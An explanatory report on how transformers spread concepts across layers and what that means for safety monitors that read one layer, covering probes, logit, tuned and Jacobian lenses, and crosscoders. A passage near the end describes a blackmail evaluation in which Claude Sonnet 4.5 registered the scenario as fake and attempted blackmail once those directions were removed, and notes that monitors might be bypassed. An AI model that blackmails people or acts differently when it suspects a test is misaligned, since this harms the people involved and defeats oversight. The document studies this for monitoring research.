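# How transformers spread the meaning of a concept across layers, and what this means for safety monitors

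## What are layers, representations and concepts in a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, including those used in ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, runs them through a stack of layers, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Between input and output, the text is represented as long lists of numbers. Researchers can often tell from these numbers whether, for example, a statement is false or a request is harmful. Some safety monitors therefore test the numbers at one layer, either in addition to checking the text or instead of it. How much such a monitor misses depends on where in the stack the model forms the relevant concept, and on whether it does so in one place or across several layers.

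### Layers and token positions

A transformer computes one vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. These activations form a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 96,000 activations. A monitor that reads one layer at the last token uses only one of them.

A column starts with an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token. Each layer then does its work in two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

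h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after l layers. The attention part computes its output from the vectors h(l), and the MLP computes its own from h(l) plus the attention output. Applying the rule again and again gives the vector after L layers:

h(L) = h(0) + outputs of layer 1 + outputs of layer 2 + … + outputs of layer L

A vector at a late layer is a sum that includes a contribution from every earlier layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what is already there.

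Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. Layer 20, for example, computes its output from the sum of everything below it, so a change at layer 3 can alter what layer 20 adds. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that features from layer 3 are still present in the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 receives only the total and cannot retrieve layer 3's output separately. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this omission is mostly harmless because, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to a fixed linear step and one scaling factor, which reweights the contributions but leaves them additive.

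Some newer models do not follow the plain rule of adding each layer's output to a single residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, describes a model with several parallel residual streams. Each layer mixes the streams using a matrix before adding its output. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models. Most of the evidence on how concepts build up comes from single-stream models.

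Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between columns. It consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head takes a weighted average of "value" vectors computed at the positions it can draw on, then adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. The weights depend on how well the positions match on criteria the head learned in training. In the models discussed here, attention is causal, so a head draws only on the current position and earlier ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) includes this restriction in its formal description of the stream.

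With causal attention, the vector at "bank" in the sentence "The bank was steep and muddy" cannot reflect the word "muddy" at any layer. If the model works out that this is a river bank, the result has to appear at a later position. Further text adds new columns but doesn't change the ones already computed. Information also has to move up at least one layer to reach a later column. A head in layer 31 takes its input from the vectors after layer 30, so a fact that first appears at layer 30 of one column can reach later columns only at layer 31 or above.

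### Concepts as directions

In this report, a concept is a property of the text or of the model's answer that people can name, such as "false" or "harmful". Barez and colleagues also count reusable units of information that have no natural description in human terms, but a monitor's designers must be able to specify what it detects.

The usual way to measure a concept is to treat it as a direction in activation space, which is a vector d with as many entries as the activation h. The concept's score is d·h, the number you get by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. One simple way to find a direction for refusal is to average the activations for many prompts that the model refuses, then subtract the average for many prompts that it answers.

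The evidence that concepts can be treated as directions is empirical, and the approach has limits. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation in some settings, but they list counterexamples in which a concept takes a curved or otherwise nonlinear form. They also caution that a direction that can push a model towards refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal. Another complication is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent many more features than their vectors have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the score for one concept is slightly affected by the others.

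For questions about layers, the most useful property of the score is that it adds up in the same way as the stream. The score of a sum is the sum of the scores:

d·h(L) = d·h(0) + d·(outputs of layer 1) + … + d·(outputs of layer L)

Researchers can therefore calculate how much each layer contributed to a concept's score at a late layer, provided that the same direction represents the concept at every layer.

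### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability. Its accuracy on new examples shows how well it can recover the concept from that layer. Many activation-based monitors are probes of this kind.

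Steering adds a vector v to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding v reliably makes the model refuse more often, that direction has some causal influence on refusal. But the model may not ordinarily produce refusals this way, because a large added vector can act through pathways that are otherwise inactive.

Ablation removes part of a network's computation to find out what depends on it. Researchers can remove a whole layer's output, one attention head, or only the part of an activation that lies along a concept's direction. They replace what they removed with zeros or an average activation. The choice matters because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, zeros typically produce activations unlike those the network had in training.

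Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so if the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that MLP carries information about the landmark.

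Copying an activation from a working run into a broken one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring either one in a broken run brings the behaviour back. If the job needs both, breaking either one stops the behaviour, and restoring only one does not help. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore easily miss part of a mechanism.

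### Where a concept can be spread

People call a concept "distributed" in three quite different senses, and for a monitor the difference is considerable.

A concept can be spread over the numbers within one vector. *The Transformer Paradigm* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) describes a token as represented by the whole ordered set of values in its vector, with no single entry needing a meaning of its own. This spread barely hinders a linear probe, because the probe weighs all the entries at once. The spread also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. After such a rotation, a concept that had taken up a thousand entries could lie along a single axis.

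A concept is spread over layers when many layers each add part of its score. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a probe at layer 10 can pick up what the first ten layers added and did not cancel, but not what later layers add.

When a concept is spread over token positions, the relevant information sits in different columns. For example, a message may be harmful only because of the combination of requests in its first and last sentences. Attention can bring information about both requests together at a later position, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that this will happen at the position the monitor reads.

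We can infer little about one kind of spreading from another. For example, a concept might occupy a single axis of the vector but take twenty layers to reach its full strength.

### What "decided" can mean

Claims that a model has "decided" something by a certain layer, or by a certain point in its answer, are ambiguous in a similar way.

The weakest reading is that the outcome is readable, meaning a probe can recover it. But a flexible enough probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the model, so one check is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Readability also comes in degrees. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes probes that work on data like their training data from probes that still work without retraining when the researchers systematically alter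 the inputs.

A stronger claim is that the model causally uses the representation, so that altering it changes what the model does. A probe cannot establish this, because the information it finds may be left over from earlier processing. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) confined linear probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, yet the probes' directions became much better at steering the model, especially in early and middle layers. Ordinary probes evidently rely in part on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on later computation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that the features closest to the direction of a probe for true and false statements were a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Intervening on features selected for both closeness and how active they were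 flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting for closeness alone.

An outcome is committed once nothing later overturns it. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, places this point at the earliest layer after which the prediction stays identical to the final one. In language models, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that later layers eventually replace roughly 60–80% of the top guesses decoded from early layers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to successive points in an answer, and counts a model as committed only from the point after which every further check gives the correct answer. Because these definitions depend on what happens later, a monitor that watches a model live can detect only that a prediction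 has not changed yet, not that it is committed.

An experiment in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three meanings. The researchers had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, write several lines before giving a yes-or-no verdict on simple arithmetic questions, such as whether a sum is even. At each token they computed the model's relative probability of "yes" and "no". In the main tests, the model committed to its answer early. On average, 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, the preference for it reached at least 88%, and the model kept favoring that answer from then on. The preference was also readable, since linear readouts from a single layer tracked it with correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. But steering the activations could shift the preference without reliably changing the answer that the model wrote. In eight runs, the model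 committed early to a wrong answer.

### An eight-layer example

An invented case shows how these distinctions work with numbers. Suppose that a model has eight layers, that the concept is "this request is harmful", and that the model refuses if the final score exceeds 2. The embedding contributes nothing, and the layers add the following amounts:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
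| Adds | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Running total | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

No layer reaches the threshold of 2 on its own. Layer 4 contributes the most, 1.1, but without it the total is still 2.9, so the model refuses anyway. Removing layers 3 and 4 together leaves exactly 2.0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the model no longer refuses. A researcher who removed only one layer at a time would see the model refuse every time and could wrongly conclude that none of the eight layers matters.

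Which layer seems to make the decision depends on the threshold. The running total passes 2 at layer 4, but if the threshold were 3, the crossing would move to layer 5, even though every layer would add the same amount as before. Removing layer 4 would now prevent the refusal, because the total would reach only 2.9. So whether layer 4 is necessary depends as much on the threshold as on what happens in layer 4.

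The concept may well be readable before the running total crosses the model's threshold of 2. A monitor at layer 3 would get a score of 1.5, and it can use a different threshold from the model's. If harmless requests rarely score above 1 at that layer, 1.5 is a good warning sign. The model acts on the final total of 4.0, to which seven of the eight layers contributed positively. The total stays above 2 from layer 4 onwards, but the refusal was not yet certain at that point, because the model would have complied if the last four layers had together subtracted 0.6.

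The figures for removal are calculated as if the remaining layers still added the same amounts. In a real transformer, later layers often add different amounts because they compute their outputs from the altered sum.

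## What can be read at each layer as a model processes text?

The eight-layer example started from known scores, but in a real model researchers must estimate what each layer holds. Some train a probe for a chosen concept at every layer, and others convert an intermediate layer's activation into a list of words. With both methods, different concepts become readable at different depths. The early layers are the hardest to interpret, because a poor reading there can mean either that the concept is absent or that the method cannot decode it.

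### Probing BERT layer by layer

BERT is a language model Google released in 2018. Its attention runs in both directions, so the vector at "bank" can reflect words that come later in the sentence. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick looked for the depth at which BERT represents different kinds of grammar and meaning. They trained probes for eight labelling tasks, including naming a word's part of speech and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference).

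Each probe received a weighted mix of all the layers:

mix = γ · (s0·h(0) + s1·h(1) + … + sL·h(L))

The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. Training sets these numbers along with the probe's own weights, so a layer that helps with the task tends to get a larger s. The average layer for the task is then:

average layer = 0·s0 + 1·s1 + … + L·sL

A probe's average layer does not show whether the information is concentrated or spread out. A probe with half its weight on layer 6 and half on layer 10 has an average layer of 8, and so does a probe that splits its weight evenly between layers 1 and 15.

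Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how much adding that layer improved the score. In the 24-layer version of BERT, this "expected layer" was between 3 and 4 for parts of speech, between 6 and 7 for semantic roles (who did what to whom) and between 9 and 10 for coreference. This order resembles the sequence of steps in traditional language-processing software. The learned weights separated the tasks much less clearly, with averages from about layer 12 to about layer 16. Individual sentences could depart from the order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes labelled Toronto as a place at lower layers and as an organisation higher up, after the role of "smoked" had become clear.

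In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined these results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and found the evidence for separate stages inconclusive. Their own probe also accounted for token positions, random seeds and the stage of the probe's training, and they found stronger regularities in these than in depth alone. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can do well at part-of-speech tagging with little more than the word itself, and a low average layer may reflect the task more than the model.

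*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, also 2022) grouped the activations of seven models into clusters without choosing tasks in advance, then checked which known categories the clusters matched. In the lower layers, many clusters consisted of words with a similar form, such as a shared ending. Clusters based on grammatical relations were more common in the middle and higher layers. Some clusters matched none of the categories well, and probes could miss these because they test only for what their designers chose.

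### Turning a middle activation into words

At the top of the stack, a language model normalises the last vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for every token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to a middle layer:

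logit lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

The output is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers shown, the lens produces vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. This order is expected if the model must identify the animal before recalling its number of legs.

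The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the output. This approximation is reasonable near the top of the stack, where few layers remain to change anything, but poor lower down. On one prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" at layers below 58% of the model's depth. The nonsense came from the lens, since another method found meaningful words at some of the same layers.

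The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the change in directions. It gives each layer its own matrix A and vector b:

tuned lens(h(l)) = logit lens(A·h(l) + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens is therefore a probe for the final prediction, and it can find signs of an answer before the model has computed it. On the prompt just mentioned, the answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. A researcher relying on this lens would place the answer too early and could easily overlook the intermediate step.

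### From common words to specific ones

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow predictions through four open models released between 2019 and 2024. They cut Wikipedia articles off at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, though those ten make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced nearly 80% of these first-layer predictions, and almost all of those from outside the thousand most common tokens.

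The paper calls this pattern "guess-then-refine". In early layers, attention has added little context, so the safest prediction is a common word. As attention adds more context in later layers, more specific words replace the common ones.

The model itself may not be making these guesses. If an early activation contains little information about the next word, a lens trained to match the final prediction does best by predicting common words, whatever the model is doing. Gupta and colleagues tested for such a bias by training a lens with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most common token. That token still dominated the lens's predictions in early layers, so they concluded that the pattern reflects the information in the activations. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's early advantage over the logit lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came almost entirely from b, which is the same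 for every input. The two results are compatible if early activations contain little readable information about the next word. In that case, the 80% replacement rate mainly measures how late the information arrives, and does not show that the model first predicted "the" and then revised that prediction 80% of the time.

The right word appears at different depths for different parts of speech. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since a lens that favours common words in early layers will sometimes be right. But the order was similar when the researchers recorded the last time a word reached a given rank, which is a better test of whether it stayed there.

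For factual questions that Pythia answered correctly with a single token, the answer reached the top rank at around layer 15. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. The three averages come from different numbers of prompts (409, 846 and 924), so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution. Still, a reading at layer 20 would usually be too early to find the first token but late enough to find the third.

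For questions with fixed options, the models first ranked the valid options highest and then chose among them. Gupta and colleagues checked this without a lens, using activation patching. They took an activation from a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer beyond roughly the middle of the stack. By that depth the activation already determined the kind of answer, although the model continued choosing between the options in later layers.

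### What the second half of the stack adds

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much the later layers contribute. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on ten school-level maths problems. They compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the vector it was added to:

relative contribution = ‖attention output + MLP output‖ / ‖h(l)‖

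The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the stack, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The layers' outputs also changed direction around the middle. Through much of the first half, they tended to subtract from what was already in the residual stream, while in the second half they tended to reinforce it.

A layer with a small ratio can still be important. The residual stream grows as outputs accumulate, so an output of the same size is a smaller fraction of the stream at layer 60 than at layer 10. The researchers therefore also tested the effect of skipping layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed what later layers added, but it affected the model's prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

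When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect only at later ones, however, layers in the second half of the model had almost no influence, except for some at the very top. Predictions read out with the logit lens also began to match the final prediction from the middle layers onwards. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the first half gathers information that the rest of the text can use, while the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token. This suggests that a monitor may be able to read a concept first worked out at layer 60 at that token's position, but that the concept may have little effect on activations at later positions. Ten maths problems are a narrow basis for that conclusion, although the paper reports similar main results for other Llama and Qwen models.

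### How the Jacobian lens works

The tuned lens finds what correlates with the final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to find what an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the slopes of the network. If one entry of a middle activation increases slightly, every entry of the final activation changes by some amount, and the Jacobian is the matrix of all these rates of change. The lens uses an average:

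J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the activation at layer l and position t. The average runs over positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. To compute it, the researchers run the model on a sample and store the activations. They then work backwards from each entry of the final activation to find how strongly it depends on each entry at layer l, which gives one row of the matrix. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they stopped one layer before the end, because the last layer sometimes added noise.) The result is one fixed matrix per layer, which replaces everything above that layer:

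J-lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l)·h(l)))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the Gemma example, the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens does, and shows body parts such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, explains why slopes behave differently from a trained map. A trained map picks up anything that usually accompanies a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to reach. A slope describes the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation contains at that layer. The comparisons in Anthropic's paper fit this explanation. The J-lens found known intermediate steps better than the other two lenses on all six kinds of prompt the researchers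 tried, but it was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token prediction.

Averaging has a cost. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v is a product of three quantities:

‖J(l)·v‖ = a(v) · ρτ(v) · ρc(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of v's effect on the final activations. The other two, ρτ and ρc, lie between 0 and 1. ρτ measures how steady the effect is over later token positions, and ρc measures how consistent it is across contexts. If a direction pushed the final activation one way in half of all contexts and equally far the opposite way in the other half, its effects would average to zero, and the lens would not detect it however strong those effects were.

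### Where the lens finds readable concepts

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by percentage depth, from 0 to 100. In roughly the first third, the J-lens produced mostly noise. From about layer 38 to about layer 92, it gave recognisable concepts, many of which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it switched to the next token. For example, when the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word across a range of middle layers. In the final layers, the lens gave "edly", the end of the word "crookedly" in the copied sentence.

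Several measurements change at about the same depths. At a depth of around 38, the lens's scores become concentrated on a few words, and its top word begins to persist from one token position to the next. That persistence fades in the last layers, while agreement with the next token rises sharply. Similarities among the lens's word directions also divide the layers into early, middle and late blocks, a coarser grouping than the four stages of inference that other researchers have proposed.

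All of these measurements rely on the J-lens, so the empty early layers could be a fault of the method. The paper leaves this open. The J-lens uses one fixed matrix to approximate all the remaining layers, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-8B the error of this approximation was larger the further a layer was from the output. Their theory relies partly on activations following a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which Ostrow and colleagues point out they do not, but the measured error does not depend on that assumption. *R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* describes a small change to the backward calculation that reveals relevant concepts the J-lens misses entirely. The lower edge of the band may therefore move as the tools improve.

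The blocks also vary between models. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but the blocks were less clean, and the middle one looked more like two or three overlapping bands. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* tested a much older and smaller model and found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens also did worse on a task chosen because the theory behind it predicted it would do better. The sharp edges at 38 and 92 are best treated as specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

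### A small share of the activation with large effects

The J-lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, but only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few such directions can reconstruct its J-space component. This component never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained.

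A concept's J-space component affects what the model says much more than its share of the variance suggests. The researchers divided vectors for whole concepts, such as a sport or a country, into a J-space component, which held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and swapped its representation for that of a different item. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space components, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder, scaled to the same size.

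Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction to which the lens responds strongly may explain almost any share of the variance, because variance measures how much activations differ along the direction, while the lens measures the downstream effect of those differences. The weights of later layers also amplify these directions more than others. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

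Researchers suppressed the J-space to find out what depends on it. At each token position, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions from the activation. They spared directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment, judge grammar and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero under the strongest suppression. Its performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

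A concept can also affect a model's output without acting through the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had been readable with the lens in every case, but the model used that representation for only some of the tasks.

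This limits what the lens can offer a safety monitor, although it does pick up some relevant concepts. In a test that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it had written anything. When those and related directions were removed throughout the middle layers, the model described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Nanda considers such results less reliable than those on single answers, because removing a direction may simply stop the model from writing the word "test", which then changes everything that follows. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, since well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it, as the Spanish continuation did.

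### Does a middle band count against spreading?

Concepts are readable mainly in a band of middle layers, but that band is too wide to suggest that models keep them in one place. It runs from 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which would be about 43 layers in an 80-layer model. The band's lower edge is also weak evidence of where a concept comes from, because early layers may have built much of it before the lens could read it.

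One experiment does point to a narrow transition. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. Without using the J-lens, they measured how close the activation at that position was to the activation for each unblended name. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country, then switched abruptly to the other at a threshold proportion. The model apparently settles on one reading of an ambiguous word at a fairly specific depth. However, identifying a single word is much simpler than determining whether a long request is harmful.

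Moving concepts between token positions also seems to depend on relatively few attention heads. The researchers selected the 1% of heads in the band that best preserved and strengthened J-lens directions. In a separate test, they added the direction for a word while the model was reading a question, and the model could name the word in 54% of trials. Removing the selected heads lowered the rate to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The selected heads lie mostly in the first half of the band, which broadly agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the upper half of the layers has little effect on later tokens.

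Within the band, the contents change from layer to layer. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens applied to Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the intermediate result 21 first at a depth of around 71, then 42 at around 79, and the answer 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which each number mattered. It is uncertain how general this is. Csordás and colleagues found no sign in Llama 3.1 8B that later steps of a calculation used deeper layers, and Nanda could not reproduce the arithmetic result on Qwen. Nanda suggests this may be due to experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities. In models that do calculate in this way, a reading at a depth of 71 would show 21 but not the answer.

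Reading only one layer can miss much of what is present across several. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, and counted a word as present if it was among the J-lens's top 25 at any layer in the band. At each comma, about six of the words read so far were present by that count, but only one or two were in the top 25 at any single layer. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because checking many layers gives each word more chances to reach the top 25 by luck.

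## Is one concept spread over several layers or copied from one to the next?

A concept may be readable at ten layers for several reasons. One layer may have produced it, and the residual stream then carried it to later layers. Later layers may also have amplified what that layer produced. Or several layers may each have computed part of the concept, so that it is complete only once all of them have contributed. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. Of these possibilities, it is the biggest problem for a monitor that reads a single layer, because a layer partway through the computation contains only an unfinished version of the concept.

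The three cases are easy to confuse. In these invented figures, the concept's final score is always 3:

| | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Layer 4 adds | Final score | Final score without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried along | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Amplified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Computed jointly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the amplified case, layers 3 and 4 strengthen the concept only if it is already there, so removing layer 2 leaves none of it. In the joint case, layers 3 and 4 add their share even without layer 2. The two cases give the same score at every depth when no layer is removed. Most methods for following concepts across layers only describe activations, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

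### Logic gates scattered over many layers

A hand-built network shows what pure joint computation would look like. Suppose the network receives 100 true-or-false inputs, only a few of which are true at once, and must compute the logical AND of every pair, with one output for each of the 4,950 pairs. A single MLP can do this with far fewer neurons than outputs. Each neuron responds to many pairs, and the result for one pair comes from combining many neurons, whose errors largely average out.

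If we divide the residual stream into separate parts for inputs and outputs, we can move each neuron of the original MLP to a randomly chosen layer in a stack of ten without changing what it does. Every neuron takes its input from the input part and adds its result to the output part, so no neuron affects what another receives. After layer 10, the sum of their contributions equals the output of the original MLP.

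After layer 5, only about half of the neurons have contributed, so the result for any pair is weaker than it will be at the end. It is also harder to distinguish from the results for other pairs, because fewer errors have averaged out. No single layer contains a particular AND gate. To read one before the end, a researcher would need to combine neurons from all ten MLPs, including those that have not yet added anything to the stream.

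Real models might well do something similar. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, argue that it would be natural in a model with more layers than its computation has steps. If a step needs many neurons that don't have to work in sequence, they can sit in different layers. A single layer may also be too narrow for all the neurons a step needs. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes theoretical results in which a network needs more width to compute a family of logical functions than a layer needs to store their results. A network could get around that limit by spreading the neurons over several layers.

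### How a crosscoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few features, chosen from a learned set of thousands. Each feature has a direction and, for each token, a strength. The features are whatever proves useful in training, so they may not match concepts that people can name.

Training a separate SAE on every layer produces many duplicate features. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, give the example of two features that persist through five layers and together produce a third, which is present in the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs would yield 13 features instead of three.

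Their alternative, the crosscoder, learns a single set of features for all layers at once. Its encoder combines the activations at one token position from every layer:

f = ReLU(W_enc(1)·h(1) + W_enc(2)·h(2) + … + W_enc(L)·h(L) + b)

Each layer has its own learned matrix W_enc(l). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f lists one strength per feature, and these strengths apply to all layers. The decoder then reconstructs each layer from the same list:

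ĥ(l) = W_dec(l)·f + b(l)

A feature has a different decoder vector at each layer. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature appears there, and its direction can change from layer to layer. Training minimises this loss:

loss = Σ_l ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + Σ_l Σ_i f_i · ‖W_dec,i(l)‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature i by its strength times the length of its decoder vector, summed over the layers. A feature that appears in many layers therefore adds a larger penalty than one that appears in a few, but it can still reduce the total loss if it replaces duplicates in separate layers.

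### What the first crosscoders found

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary results from a crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a clearly lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, so the activations must contain a good deal of structure that repeats from layer to layer. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

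The researchers then plotted the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen features across layers. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, usually gradually but sometimes abruptly. Many had considerable strength at most or even all layers. When the researchers limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed fairly evenly with the width of the window, so there was no obvious point at which a narrower window would be enough.

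The measured directions of features drifted substantially across layers, even where the features remained strong, though they were much more stable than chance would produce. If the residual stream merely carried a feature upwards, its direction would stay the same. Another crosscoder, trained on the activations before an MLP and on that MLP's output, partly explains the drift. Some features appeared only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both, often with rather different directions in the two places. The MLP seems to pass many features on without changing their meaning, but along a new direction. This is a kind of copying, although a probe trained on one layer could easily miss the copy at another.

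Lindsey and colleagues write that gradual growth is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but that a layer could also produce a feature outright and the next layer amplify it. Both would give decoder vectors that lengthen over several layers, so they did not conclude that the model computes its features jointly across layers. They thought that settling the question would ideally take an analysis of the circuits involved.

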